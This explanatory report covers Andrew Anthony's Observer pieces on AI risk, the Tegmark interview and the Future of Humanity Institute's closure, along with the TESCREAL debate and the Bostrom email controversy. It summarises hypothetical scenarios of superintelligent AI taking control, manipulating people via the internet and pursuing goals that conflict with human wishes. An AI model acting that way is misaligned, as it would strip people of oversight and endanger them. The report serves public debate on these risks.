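# Andrew Anthony's Observer Journalism on AI Risk

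## Who is Andrew Anthony, and what is the dispute he has written about?

Andrew Anthony is a British journalist who has written for the Guardian since 1990 and also for the Observer. His two known articles on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) ran in the Observer when it was the Guardian's Sunday sister paper. He is a general feature writer, and AI is one of many subjects he covers. His book *On Penalties* (2000) is about the penalty kick in football, and *The Fall-Out: How a Guilty Liberal Lost His Innocence* (2007) is about how the attacks of 11 September 2001 changed his politics. He is also the UK correspondent of the New Zealand Listener, a current affairs and culture magazine. Its *Andrew Anthony* page lists pieces on abuse in the Church of England and on how Mohamed Al Fayed, the former owner of Harrods, escaped justice.

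The first of the two articles is a 2017 interview with the physicist Max Tegmark, who wants people to plan for superintelligence (an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field) before anyone builds it. The second, from 2024, is about the closure of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University research centre that studied threats to human survival. This report was written without consulting the text of either article. It relies on independent writing about them and on the published work of the people in them, so it cannot give Anthony's wording, his interviewees' quotations or his opinions. He may also have written about AI elsewhere.

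Even with the text to hand, it is hard to tell an author's views from an interview feature, a long article built around a conversation with one person, usually with some description, some biography and perhaps a comment from somebody else. The writer picks the questions and decides which answers to keep. Those decisions show what the writer thought readers would find interesting or doubtful, but much less about what the writer believes. A writer who lets a prediction of catastrophe pass without comment may agree with it, think it too weak to need an answer, or have run out of space. A hostile question can come from conviction or from a wish to draw out a better reply. Editors also influence the result, since they often choose the subject and normally write the headline.

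A writer's opinion is easier to find when they use a loaded word outside quotation marks. In *Friends like these*, a Listener piece about Elon Musk's interest in British politics, Anthony (2025) calls Musk's declarations about British politicians "hysterical". The same passage reports Musk's demand that the prime minister, Keir Starmer, must go, but "hysterical" is Anthony's own word. The piece shows that he is willing to pass judgement in his own voice, though it doesn't show what he thinks about AI.

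### The fear of extinction

The dispute is about how seriously to take the possibility that AI could destroy humanity, and what people neglect when they worry about it. Those who take the possibility most seriously call it an existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later founded the Future of Humanity Institute, defined the term in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. It means a risk that, if it came about, "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

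Bostrom reached this definition by sorting risks by scope (how many people they threaten) and intensity (how badly they affect each person). Only a risk that is both global and terminal counts as existential. Thinning of the ozone layer is global, but humanity can endure it, while genocide is terminal for its victims but local. He classed even a world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover from either.

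Part of the definition concerns extinction, and the rest depends on what one takes humanity's potential to be. Bostrom had a demanding view of that potential. He called one class of existential disaster "crunches", meaning futures in which human life goes on but humankind never develops into "posthumanity". Someone who sees no reason for people to become posthuman has no reason to call such a future a disaster. The definition therefore depends on a contested ideal, though most people who use the term today probably have extinction in mind.

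Bostrom listed AI fourth among sudden routes to extinction, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. He ranked them roughly by probability, as a starting point for discussion. He warned that people might give a superintelligence the wrong goals. In his example, a machine told to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. A badly chosen goal and enough power to pursue it could cause this without any malice. He added that humanity cannot learn to manage such risks by trial and error, because it would not survive the first error, and that the harm is much greater if one counts the welfare of future generations.

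That last thought became central to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Longtermism grew out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good, and people from both have done much to spread concern about AI. The concern now reaches well beyond them. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Such a survey cannot measure the danger itself, but its results make it hard to treat the fear as confined to a small sect.

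### The critics and the TESCREAL label

Critics of extinction warnings make two complaints that are easy to confuse. They say the fear of extinction distracts from harms caused by AI systems already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and concentrated corporate power. They also say the fear benefits the people building AI. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres combined both complaints in 2023 under the acronym TESCREAL.

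The letters stand for seven overlapping sets of ideas. Transhumanism is the hope of overcoming the limits of body and mind through technology. Extropianism, a 1990s movement, extended that hope to uploading minds and settling space. Singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence and want to help bring it about, while cosmists look forward to people merging with machines. Rationalism here means a community that formed around the web forum LessWrong, whose founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that superintelligence will kill everyone if anybody builds it. The last two are effective altruism and longtermism.

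DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the research institute that Gebru founded, outlines the argument. Gebru and Torres trace the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could match people at most intellectual work, to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century. They argue that the tradition's attitudes to race, class, sex and disability survive in the movement to build AGI. They say the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while their makers use the language of safety to "evade accountability". The main historical link is transhumanism, a term that the biologist and eugenicist Julian Huxley popularised in 1957. Gebru and Torres do not claim that everyone who works on AGI holds these views, a caveat that Jaiswal (2025) quotes when summarising their paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle*.

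Torres adds a moral argument against longtermism. If trillions of people might live in the future, a longtermist should consider it worse for them never to be born than for the eight billion people alive now to die. That would seem to justify neglecting or even harming present people for the sake of that future. Torres, who once wrote as a transhumanist, calls the bundle a secular religion. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) describes how Torres applies this view to the industry's own quarrels. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI development and the investor Marc Andreessen wants it to go faster, but Torres sees this as a family dispute between people who share a faith that technology can remake humanity.

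Not all of the critics dismiss human extinction as science fiction. Torres told Religion News Service that even the best outcome of the race to AGI is one in which technology sidelines and eliminates our species. Torres rejects the ideal of a posthuman future and regards it as the source of the danger. Many of those who warn about AI still want to reach that future safely.

The most detailed reply comes from inside the rationalist community. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for a magazine close to effective altruism, Brennan grants that the label describes something real. Yudkowsky and Andreessen can argue with each other only because both assume that AI will do much to decide the future and that minds descended from ours should spread among the stars. But Brennan argues that Torres treats people who hold one of the seven beliefs as if they held all of them, when an effective altruist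 may well fear advanced AI and have no interest in transhumanism. Brennan also defends the strange thought experiments that Torres finds sinister, arguing that moral philosophers of every school use such cases to test principles and that Torres offers little evidence that effective altruists have acted on the repugnant ones.

Brennan's answer on longtermism is simpler. Most people who worry about AI expect it to arrive within decades, so the disagreement with Torres is about facts. Anyone who believes that AI might cause extinction in 30 years will put it ahead of climate change, whatever they think about future generations. This seems right, because a one in ten chance that everyone alive will die is alarming even without counting trillions of future people. An idea's eugenic origins, however well Gebru and Torres establish them, also can't make the danger larger or smaller. But Brennan's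 reply hardly addresses their complaint about power, since a company can harm people and escape accountability whether or not its founders are right about superintelligence.

The philosopher Seth Lazar, who belongs to neither group, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and ignores other strands in the history of AI. He also said that few scholars have engaged with the idea because Gebru and Torres use social media to attack anyone who disagrees with them. Torres replied that the label is still fairly new, that its use is growing, and that there is good reason to be upset.

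By late 2026 the two sides were no nearer to agreement. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) reported for Forbes Australia from that November's Hinton Lectures in Toronto. The neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said there that nobody knows how to keep superintelligence under control, and the researcher Paul Christiano spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. A few weeks earlier, in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru had called extinction claims overblown. She said the real story was "regulatory capture", in which company leaders lobby to police themselves and so avoid liability under existing law.

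Alexander argued against suspicions of this sort. Some commentators think companies call their products deadly to advertise how powerful they are, or to keep plagiarism and water use out of the newspapers. Others think companies want rules that let only a few large, well-connected firms build AI. Alexander replies that experts outside the companies are just as worried, and that the leaders who now give these warnings gave the same ones before they had companies to promote. That is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but it is weaker against Gebru, because a sincere warning can still bring its author a favourable law. Alexander takes regulatory capture to mean strict rules that shut out competitors, whereas Gebru worries about rules too soft to bind anyone.

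Many people fit neither camp. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, dismisses extinction by 2030 as a fantasy and thinks constant talk of it has made matters worse, but he also says AI is already doing harm and poses many real risks. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* leaves open the question of extinction and objects either way to private companies having such power over the future. A person can consistently fear both biased software today and a superintelligence later. The two concerns compete for money and attention, though people disagree about how much.

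### How an article frames a dispute

Framing is how a journalist's choice of subject, sources, order and wording shapes what a dispute seems to be about, even when everything reported is accurate. Two writers covered the Hinton Lectures, for example. Field's headline is about AI "outsmarting human control". Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, has a line under the title saying that AI will probably kill most of us, according to a top researcher. Christiano, whom Wells quotes, defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems "call the shots" and an individual could no more stop them than stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. Under the 2002 definition, a takeover that everybody survived could still be an existential disaster, so a headline about control and one about death emphasize different parts of the same claim. Wells also mentions that Christiano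 had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which a reader who suspects commercial motives would want to know. Field describes him only as a former OpenAI researcher.

A reader can check four signs of an article's framing: whom the writer interviewed, who gets to reply, who has the last word, and what the writer asserts in his or her own voice. The Forbes Australia piece is easy to classify because it quotes Hinton and Christiano, no critic replies to them, the closing thought is theirs, and Field calls their message "chilling" without attributing the word to anyone. Marcus suggests a further check on the choice of interviewee. Writing about a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic whose predictions had been widely covered, he complains that the media seldom separate what such a person is in a position to know from speculation.

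The Religion News Service article is harder to classify. Its headline is a question about whether a secular religion is driving the AI race, which is Torres's framing, and it opens with a firebomb attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, for which police arrested a man who feared extinction by AI. At one point it uses the verb "explain" for Torres's account of what unites the believers, which treats the claim as settled. Yet Lazar and Brennan both get room to object, and the article's last quotation is Brennan's, about parties where half the guests think the other half is driving humanity extinct. Brennan is a critic of the TESCREAL label, but the quotation describes a world about as odd as Torres says it is, so the choice of final speaker is a poor guide to the article's leaning.

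Secondhand accounts of Anthony's two articles can identify the people he interviewed and may record what some readers objected to. They are unlikely to preserve the order in which he presents his sources, and even less likely to preserve his choice of verbs.

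## What view of AI did his 2017 interviewee represent?

Max Tegmark, whom Anthony interviewed for the Observer in 2017, is a Swedish-American physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He worked mainly on cosmology before turning to AI, and in 2014 he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. He had just published *Life 3.0: Being Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. In the interview's headline, he says that machines taking control need not be a bad thing. This is surprising from someone known for warning about them, but he makes a similar point elsewhere.

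### Three stages of life

The title of Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* comes from his way of classifying living things by how much of themselves they can redesign. John Wyatt's 2020 review, also titled *Life 3.0*, quotes his definition of life as "a process that can retain its complexity and replicate". This definition includes things that aren't made of flesh.

Life 1.0, such as bacteria, cannot learn anything during its lifetime. Humans are Life 2.0. They can learn languages and job skills, which Tegmark compares to installing new software, but they mostly have to keep the hardware they were born with. Life 3.0, which doesn't exist yet, could redesign both its software and its hardware. In a 2018 TED talk (transcript on Amara), Tegmark suggested that pacemakers and artificial knees have perhaps made us Life 2.1.

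The last stage matters because a machine that can improve its own design may also get better at improving it. The mathematician I. J. Good described this possibility, now called an intelligence explosion, in 1965. Tegmark calls it controversial. He defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals, a definition that leaves out feelings and consciousness.

### Competence without malice

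Like Bostrom, Tegmark fears a capable machine whose goals conflict with ours, not a malicious one, and he complains that Hollywood makes people afraid of the wrong thing. His usual illustration, given in Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, is an anthill on land that a hydroelectric project is about to flood. The person in charge has nothing against ants, but wants the electricity and is more powerful than they are. In the TED talk he used a real case, saying that the people who drove the West African black rhino extinct did not hate rhinos.

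A machine could acquire such a goal without anybody intending it. In a video for Big Think, Tegmark imagines telling a self-driving taxi to get to the airport as fast as possible. The passenger arrives covered in vomit and chased by helicopters, and when he protests that this isn't what he wanted, the taxi replies that it is exactly what he asked for.

Suppose that a normal drive takes 40 minutes and a reckless one takes 25. The passenger also cares about comfort, the law and the lives of pedestrians, but he has mentioned only the time. A driverless taxi that ranks journeys by duration alone will choose the reckless one. An extra rule about speed limits would exclude some bad journeys but leave others, such as a legal route with violent braking at every corner. A human driver doesn't need every wish spelled out, since she already shares most of them. A more capable taxi makes the problem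 worse because it can find more extreme ways to save time.

Tegmark describes three difficulties. A machine must understand what people want, adopt those goals, and keep them as it becomes more intelligent. He illustrates the second by remarking that any parent knows the difference between a child who understands an instruction and one who follows it, and the third with his own children, who gradually lost interest in Lego. The taxi example illustrates only the first difficulty. It has dated, since a present-day chatbot can easily list what a hurried passenger would still object to, although a machine that knows what people want may still not act on it.

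Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a machine might not keep its goals, because what it learns about the world may undermine them. Many researchers expect a machine to protect its goals, since it is less likely to achieve them if they change, but it also has a reason to learn as much as it can. Tegmark imagines an AI whose task is to get as many souls as possible into heaven. It starts by encouraging compassion and church attendance. Once it has a complete scientific understanding of human beings, it discovers that there are no souls, so its goal no longer refers to anything. A goal such as making human life as meaningful as possible might fail in the same way. Tegmark adds that people already subvert the goal evolution gave them when they use contraceptives.

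How dangerous such a machine would be depends on its power. Tegmark argues that humans control tigers by being smarter, not stronger, so smarter machines could control humans. They would not need robot bodies. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* points out that a superintelligence with an internet connection could make money on financial markets and pay or manipulate people to act for it. It concludes only that people might lose control of the planet if they are no longer the smartest on it. The tiger comparison can't support much more than that, because people, unlike tigers, have the chance to design what might control them.

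### From utopia to extinction

Tegmark thinks losing control need not be a catastrophe. In the Big Think video, he illustrates friendly AI with the example of babies, who live among people far more intelligent than they are. This normally works out well because the parents want what is good for the child. The comparison is probably the closest parallel to the Observer's headline.

*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises the twelve futures that the book describes. In the gentler ones, people and superintelligences coexist under a system of property rights, or an AI dictator enforces strict rules with most people's approval. A "protector god" AI looks after human happiness so discreetly that many people doubt it exists. A "zookeeper" AI keeps some humans alive, and they lament their fate. AI "conquerors" get rid of humanity by a method that nobody understands. In three futures superintelligence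 never arrives, because a surveillance state bans the research, people go back to living rather like the Amish, or humanity destroys itself first.

Some of these futures are hard to class as good or bad. In the "descendants" future, AIs replace humans but give them a graceful exit, so that people feel like the parents of a brilliant child. Tegmark said in the TED talk that some of his colleagues would accept human extinction on those terms. He objected that the descendants might be unconscious, and that people who don't want to go extinct should have a say. He was also uneasy about keeping a superintelligence under human control as an "enslaved god", partly because of the power this would give whoever controlled it.

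### Why start early?

In his October 2017 article *How To Make AI The Best Thing To Happen To Us* (New Hampshire Public Radio), Tegmark describes a race between the growing power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it. People made mistakes with fire and cars, then invented fire extinguishers and seat belts. He rules out this trial-and-error approach for nuclear weapons and superintelligence, much as Bostrom had for existential risks in general. He compares AI safety research to the work of the Apollo planners, who thought through everything that could go wrong before sending astronauts to the moon.

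He did not claim that superintelligence was close. At a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, researchers' median guess for the arrival of human-level AI was 2045, and some guessed it would take hundreds of years. In Vice's *The Divide Between People Who Hate and Love Artificial Intelligence*, an interview about the book, he said some of the questions might take 30 years to answer. If superintelligence might also arrive in 30 years, research has to begin now. The Future of Life Institute compares this to home insurance, which is worth buying even if the house will probably never burn down. That is a good argument for a modest research budget, which is what the institute was asking for. Restricting AI development would cost much more, so justifying it requires stronger evidence of danger.

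### What the reviewers objected to

*Life 3.0* received good reviews in Science, Nature and quite a few newspapers, as Undark's *In ‘Life 3.0,’ Max Tegmark Explores a Robotic Utopia — or Dystopia* noted. Frank Rose (2017) was less convinced in *When Machines Run Amok*, his Wall Street Journal review. He admired the explanations of computing but not the scenarios. Tegmark neither refutes nor champions most of them, which Rose thought made the whole exercise seem "divorced from reality". Rose also found it a little naive to ask the public what future it wants, and was irritated that the debate's website was full of promotion for the book.

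Tegmark generally answers the first complaint by saying that he isn't making forecasts. In *Let's Get Prepared!* (2015), he had already written that the most interesting question about AI is what people do about it. He told Vice much the same, adding that it mattered less whether good or bad outcomes were more likely. This doesn't fully answer Rose's point, because anyone choosing what to do needs some idea of which futures are likely. Precautions against an AI conqueror, for example, will not help much if the real danger is a human dictator with an obedient machine.

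Rose also reported that many computer scientists fiercely resisted the idea of a runaway superintelligence, and that some people called its proponents Luddites. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) reject the similar label "anti-AI", saying they want to secure the benefits of AI as well as avoid its pitfalls.

Wyatt's complaint was almost the opposite of Rose's. Rose wrote that Tegmark devotes most of the book to how things could go wrong, whereas Wyatt found it relentlessly positive and thought it had the confidence of Silicon Valley. His main objection is philosophical. He asks how humans can have the freedom to shape the future, as Tegmark urges them to, if they are purely physical systems. Tegmark doesn't address this in the TED talk or the 2017 article. Philosophers commonly reply that deliberation can be a physical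 process and still affect what happens, just as a chess program's calculations are physical and still determine its move.

Wyatt also thinks that a profound pessimism sometimes shows, and he quotes Tegmark calling humans a "historical accident". Tegmark had reached that conclusion in nearly the same words in his 2014 paper. He argued that only goals about physical quantities, such as energy or the arrangement of particles, are certain to stay well defined however much a machine learns. Humans are not the best solution to any problem of that kind, so a superintelligence with such a goal could achieve it better by eliminating them. The passage Wyatt quotes is therefore part of Tegmark's reasoning, and Tegmark's optimism depends on somebody finding a better goal in time.

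Leonardo Impett, who reviewed the book for New Left Review, complained that it contains more about the Milky Way than about how machine learning works, let alone its role in global capitalism. The point about capitalism is a little harsh. Tegmark told Scientific American that the first company to own a superintelligence would gain enormous power without anyone having voted for it, and he wants governments to tax and share the wealth that AI creates. But these worries are mostly about a future monopoly, and Impett was also asking about existing companies.

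Impett also makes a more precise technical objection. Tegmark relies on Alan Turing's thesis that any universal computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. It follows that a computation doesn't depend on the material that carries it out, and Tegmark infers that intelligence needs no body. Impett accepts Turing's thesis but not Tegmark's inference. A machine may be able to run the right program and still have no way of acquiring it, and many researchers doubted that a machine could learn about the world from Wikipedia and Twitter without touching anything. Tegmark's point about paying people to act for the machine doesn't resolve Impett's doubt, because it concerns what the machine can do rather than how it learns. The success of language models, which learn mostly from text, has since weakened that doubt considerably.

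In *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out how much Tegmark wants people to settle before a superintelligence arrives, including most of ethics and the meaning of life. Tegmark would probably not dispute this, since his 2014 paper ends with the same demand. Taken literally, the demand is to settle questions that philosophers have not settled in more than two thousand years, which fits poorly with his confidence that people can win the race.

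### His position in 2025 and 2026

In 2017 Tegmark told Vice that stopping technology was unrealistic and a "suicide recipe", because without better technology an asteroid or a supervolcano would eventually wipe people out. His institute took a similar position on AI in an explainer that Pressenza republished, saying the best way to win the race was to speed up safety research rather than impede the technology.

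Tegmark now advocates a halt to the development of superintelligence. This reverses the institute's earlier advice, though it is narrower than stopping technology, since a country could ban superintelligence and still work on asteroid defence. Conn's list of ways in which superintelligence fails to arrive does not include an ordinary law against building it. Beside Conn's summary, the institute now advertises an October 2025 survey in which three-quarters of US adults wanted strong regulation of AI. It also lists a statement Tegmark made in February 2026, after an ultimatum from the US Department of War. He wanted lawmakers to set legal red lines so that safety and basic rights would not depend on a company's internal policy.

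His tone has changed as well. InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом, який витіснить людей* (2026), a Ukrainian report on his interview with the science populariser Brian Keating, describes his view that superintelligence would be a new species because it could preserve its complexity and copy itself. His book defines life in almost exactly this way. In 2017 that definition introduced an exciting prospect. By October 2026 he was asking whether people would remain in charge of the Earth and, if not, why they should ever agree to that. He imagined robots trying to cover California with data centres and treating residents who defend their homes as an obstacle. The danger still comes from conflicting goals, as it did with the anthill, but he seems much less willing to hand over control in the hope that the goals will match.

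### What the choice of interviewee shows

Tegmark, the 2017 interviewee, was too optimistic about AI to represent the pessimists well. Vice's interviewer called the division between AI pessimists and optimists misleading, since the people most worried about superintelligence also expect the most from a friendly one. Tegmark told him that he had set out to write an optimistic book because people who think only about the downsides become paralysed by fear. He also talked about the nearer future, and the four steps he recommended in October 2017 included a ban on autonomous weapons and a fair division of the wealth from automation.

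He was also a natural target for critics of longtermism because he hoped life would spread through the cosmos and flourish for billions of years. In 2017 he spoke at the effective altruism movement's largest annual conference. An interviewer could have challenged him for frightening people or promising them too much.

A simpler explanation for the choice is that he had a book to promote. He was giving other interviews and lectures, and *Life 3.0*, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's announcement of a talk in Cambridge, carries praise from Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom. A newspaper had good reason to interview him whatever its writers thought of his argument, so the interview is not evidence that Anthony agreed with it.

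The Observer's headline, probably written by an editor, is slightly more informative. It presents the reassuring part of Tegmark's view, unlike the newspaper stories the Future of Life Institute complains about, which pair a warning from Hawking with a picture of an armed robot. But the same headline could have run above a friendly interview or a sceptical one.

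## How did his 2024 article on the Future of Humanity Institute fit into the dispute?

Anthony's second article ran in the Observer on 28 April 2024, twelve days after Oxford University closed the Future of Humanity Institute. Its headline began with "eugenics on steroids", in quotation marks, and called the institute's legacy "toxic and contested". The institute's admirers thought bureaucrats had shut down a brilliant research group. Some of its critics suspected Oxford wanted to be rid of an embarrassment, since the institute's founder, Nick Bostrom, had admitted the year before to writing a racist email. The evidence favours the admirers' explanation of the closure, though it also suggests that the institute was partly responsible for its troubles.

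### What the institute studied

The journalist Tom Ough wrote the fullest account by an outsider, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk. In 2005 James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist, gave Oxford more than £70 million. Bostrom founded the institute with a small part of it, enough to pay a few people for three years. At first they worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, such as improving people's mental abilities.

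AI became a main subject for the institute almost by accident. Anders Sandberg (2024) recalls in its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, that Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009 and found that the chapter on AI kept growing. It became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller that Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised. Meanwhile, the institute held its first conference on AI in January 2011 and hired two technical safety researchers. Many AI practitioners doubted that AI safety involved any real science, so members began publishing at the practitioners' own conferences. One former researcher, Jan Leike, later helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI on people's judgements of its answers. All the major chatbots came to use this method.

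Much of the other research dealt with how to reason about disasters that have never happened. In an early paper, Bostrom and Max Tegmark, whom Anthony interviewed in 2017, addressed the problem that the Earth's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because nobody would be here to notice if it had been destroyed. Sandberg and two colleagues studied cases where a risk estimate is more likely to be wrong than the disaster is to happen. Suppose physicists put the chance that a particle accelerator will destroy the planet at one in a billion. Suppose there is also a one in a thousand chance that their theory contains a serious error, in which case the danger is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then about one in a million, a thousand times the physicists' estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possible error. The same reasoning casts doubt on tiny, confident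 estimates of the chance of extinction by AI, though it doesn't help much in finding the right figure.

After *Superintelligence* came out, money was no longer the institute's main difficulty. Open Philanthropy, a foundation inspired by effective altruism, gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which the institute belonged. The staff grew to about 40 just before the pandemic.

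Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at the institute, told Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, that a good part of its work was poor and perhaps even harmful. She objected to treating AI, pandemics and climate change as separate risks when the same institutions and incentives help produce all three. Ough also wonders whether the institute hastened the danger it warned about. Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, called *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on AI risk, and company leaders like him might have been slower to see the power of advanced AI if Bostrom had described it less vividly. This criticism assumes that superintelligence is possible.

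### Why did Oxford close it?

On 16 April 2024 the institute replaced its website with a short statement that blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the Faculty of Philosophy. Sandberg more bluntly describes "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". The faculty froze hiring and fundraising from 2020, which left much of the record grant unspent, and in late 2023 it announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. One administrator invented a joke unit called "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails it took to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

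The former staff members in Ough's article give much the same account, but some of them also blame the institute. Staff used Gmail when they should have used Outlook and travelled without filling in risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty had to pay the monthly charges. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who used to run the institute's administration, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led its programme for young researchers, resigned with a letter saying that Bostrom put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Somebody passed the letter to the faculty, and Bostrom thought it set the institute back by about a year.

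Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of the institute, also said that the philosophers valued papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". The institute grew larger than the faculty it belonged to and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. When staff listed threats to the institute's survival in 2019, many suggested some form of administrative obstacle, although detractors joked that it had failed to foresee its own demise.

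The faculty's side of the story is mostly missing. Nearly all of Ough's sources worked at or near the institute, and he clearly admires it. The chair of the faculty declined to comment, and the university answered his detailed questions with a general statement that it regularly reviews how it organises research. Bostrom says that the university told him it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute, and that the old email had nothing to do with the decision. Oxford has not contradicted him.

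The dates partly support him. The freeze began more than two years before the email became public, and well before Sam Bankman-Fried's business empire collapsed in late 2022. Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire, had promised large sums to longtermist causes and turned out to have defrauded his customers. Neither scandal can have started the quarrel, but either could have made Oxford less willing to rescue the institute, and the university would have had little reason to say so.

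Dislike of the subject seems an unlikely motive for the closure. The Global Priorities Institute, which did similar work in a more conventional academic style, was still part of the same faculty when Ough wrote his book. Within four months of the closure, Oxford also announced a new laboratory in the Faculty of Philosophy for big-picture thinking about AI.

### The email and the apology

In 1996 Bostrom, then a 23-year-old graduate student at the London School of Economics, took part in a discussion about offensive ways of putting things on a mailing list for Extropians, an early group of transhumanists. As an example of bluntness he offered the sentence "Blacks are more stupid than whites", and said that he liked it and thought it was true. He explained that he believed black people probably had a lower average IQ, but that he did not dislike them or want anyone to treat them badly. He said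 most people would hear the sentence as an expression of hatred, and he used a racial slur to write out the hateful version, which he said was not what he meant. According to Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and Father of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email*, he also praised the idea of getting people used to offensive truths, and warned that anyone who tried it might "suffer some personal damage".

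Émile Torres, the co-author of the TESCREAL critique, came across the email 26 years later, in 2022, and wrote to people who had taken part in the discussion to check that it was genuine. In Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, Torres says that Sandberg was one of the people contacted and apparently warned Bostrom. On 9 January 2023 Bostrom published the email himself with an apology, explaining that he feared "smear campaigns" and wanted to get ahead of them. He called the email disgusting and said it did not represent his views "then or now". He wrote that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care was deeply unfair and could lead to differences in cognitive capacity. He said that whether genes also contributed to differences between groups was a question for people who knew more about it.

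The apology made things worse. The Daily Beast's *Nick Bostrom, Oxford Philosopher, Admits Writing Racist N-Word Email* pointed out that he had reprinted the slur in full. A more serious objection was that he repudiated the email without saying that its central claim was false. The words "then or now" are also hard to reconcile with an email in which he says he thinks the sentence is true. Torres found it hard to avoid concluding that he still believed it.

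Effective altruists were among the critics. A response to *[Linkpost] Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email*, on the movement's online forum, described the letter as apparent damage control that paid too little attention to the people he was apologising to. Another forum post, *Does EA understand how to apologize for things*, complained that Bostrom had filled the forum with arguments about race science by bringing up genetics and his papers on genetic enhancement, which the original email did not mention. In a comment on *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email*, one defender argued that Bostrom had no duty to lie about an "ambiguous evidence base" because of something he had said twenty-five years before. That defence assumes the evidence is ambiguous, whereas Torres says there is no evidence of genetically based differences in intelligence between such groups.

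Oxford suspended Bostrom while it investigated. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and that it believed his apology was sincere.

Torres's wider argument does not depend on that verdict. The Truthdig essay calls longtermism "eugenics on steroids" and finds similar ideas in Bostrom's later work. His 2002 paper on existential risks includes "dysgenic pressures", the worry that humanity will become less intelligent because less intellectually gifted people have more children. The paper adds that evolution is too slow for this to matter before other developments overtake it. Bostrom and Sandberg repeated the claim about fertility and IQ in a 2017 book chapter. Torres acknowledges that Bostrom has also called racism unacceptable. The examples show Bostrom's long-standing interest in heredity and intelligence, but they are much weaker evidence about longtermism in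 general, since a person can want to prevent human extinction without having any opinion about IQ.

### The headline and the readers

The Observer's headline opens with the phrase that Torres had used. The quotation marks show that the newspaper was attributing it to somebody, though Anthony may have got it from an interview or from another writer. The word "toxic" is not in quotation marks, but it is weak evidence of Anthony's opinion, because an editor probably chose it, mainly to make people read on. An editor would naturally pick the sharpest phrase in a long piece for the headline, even if the article quotes it once and then gives someone several paragraphs to reply. The headline also calls the legacy "contested", so readers at least learn that some people reject the charge.

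An earlier Guardian headline read "Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher". Ough mocks it for emphasising a single donation. Musk had given money, but the institute's most important funder was Open Philanthropy, which gave nearly £15 million in two grants but whose name few readers would have recognised.

The clearest record of readers' reactions to Anthony's article comes from effective altruists, most of whom disliked it. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum posted a link to it the day it appeared. The member thought it gave a "rather scathing" picture of the movement, found much of it unfair, and expected it to put some people off. One commenter dismissed it as a string of barely connected anecdotes that would persuade nobody. Another called it ill-informed, complained that it kept referring to Bankman-Fried, and hoped that a credible British effective altruist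 would write a balanced rebuttal about members who live frugally and give away most of their salaries. Another commenter guessed that it would cite Torres or Gebru extensively but had decided not to read it, so the guess is not evidence of whom Anthony quoted.

The discussion then turned to racism. One user thought that an association with eugenics and far-right views on race could hurt the movement more than Bankman-Fried had. The user argued that there was no evidence other members had known about his fraud, whereas racist material was appearing openly on the forum and members were complacent about it. Others replied that readers had downvoted one of the user's two examples to a score of minus 6, and that the other was a popular post denouncing a right-wing writer. Another participant found it absurd to condemn a worldwide community over one email from nearly thirty years ago.

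The user's complaint itself fell to a score of minus 43, though the score doesn't show why people voted against it. One participant thought this suggested that voters objected to hearing about the racist posts at least as much as to the posts themselves. Another proposed that the complaint had annoyed both people worried about the movement's image and people worried about free discussion.

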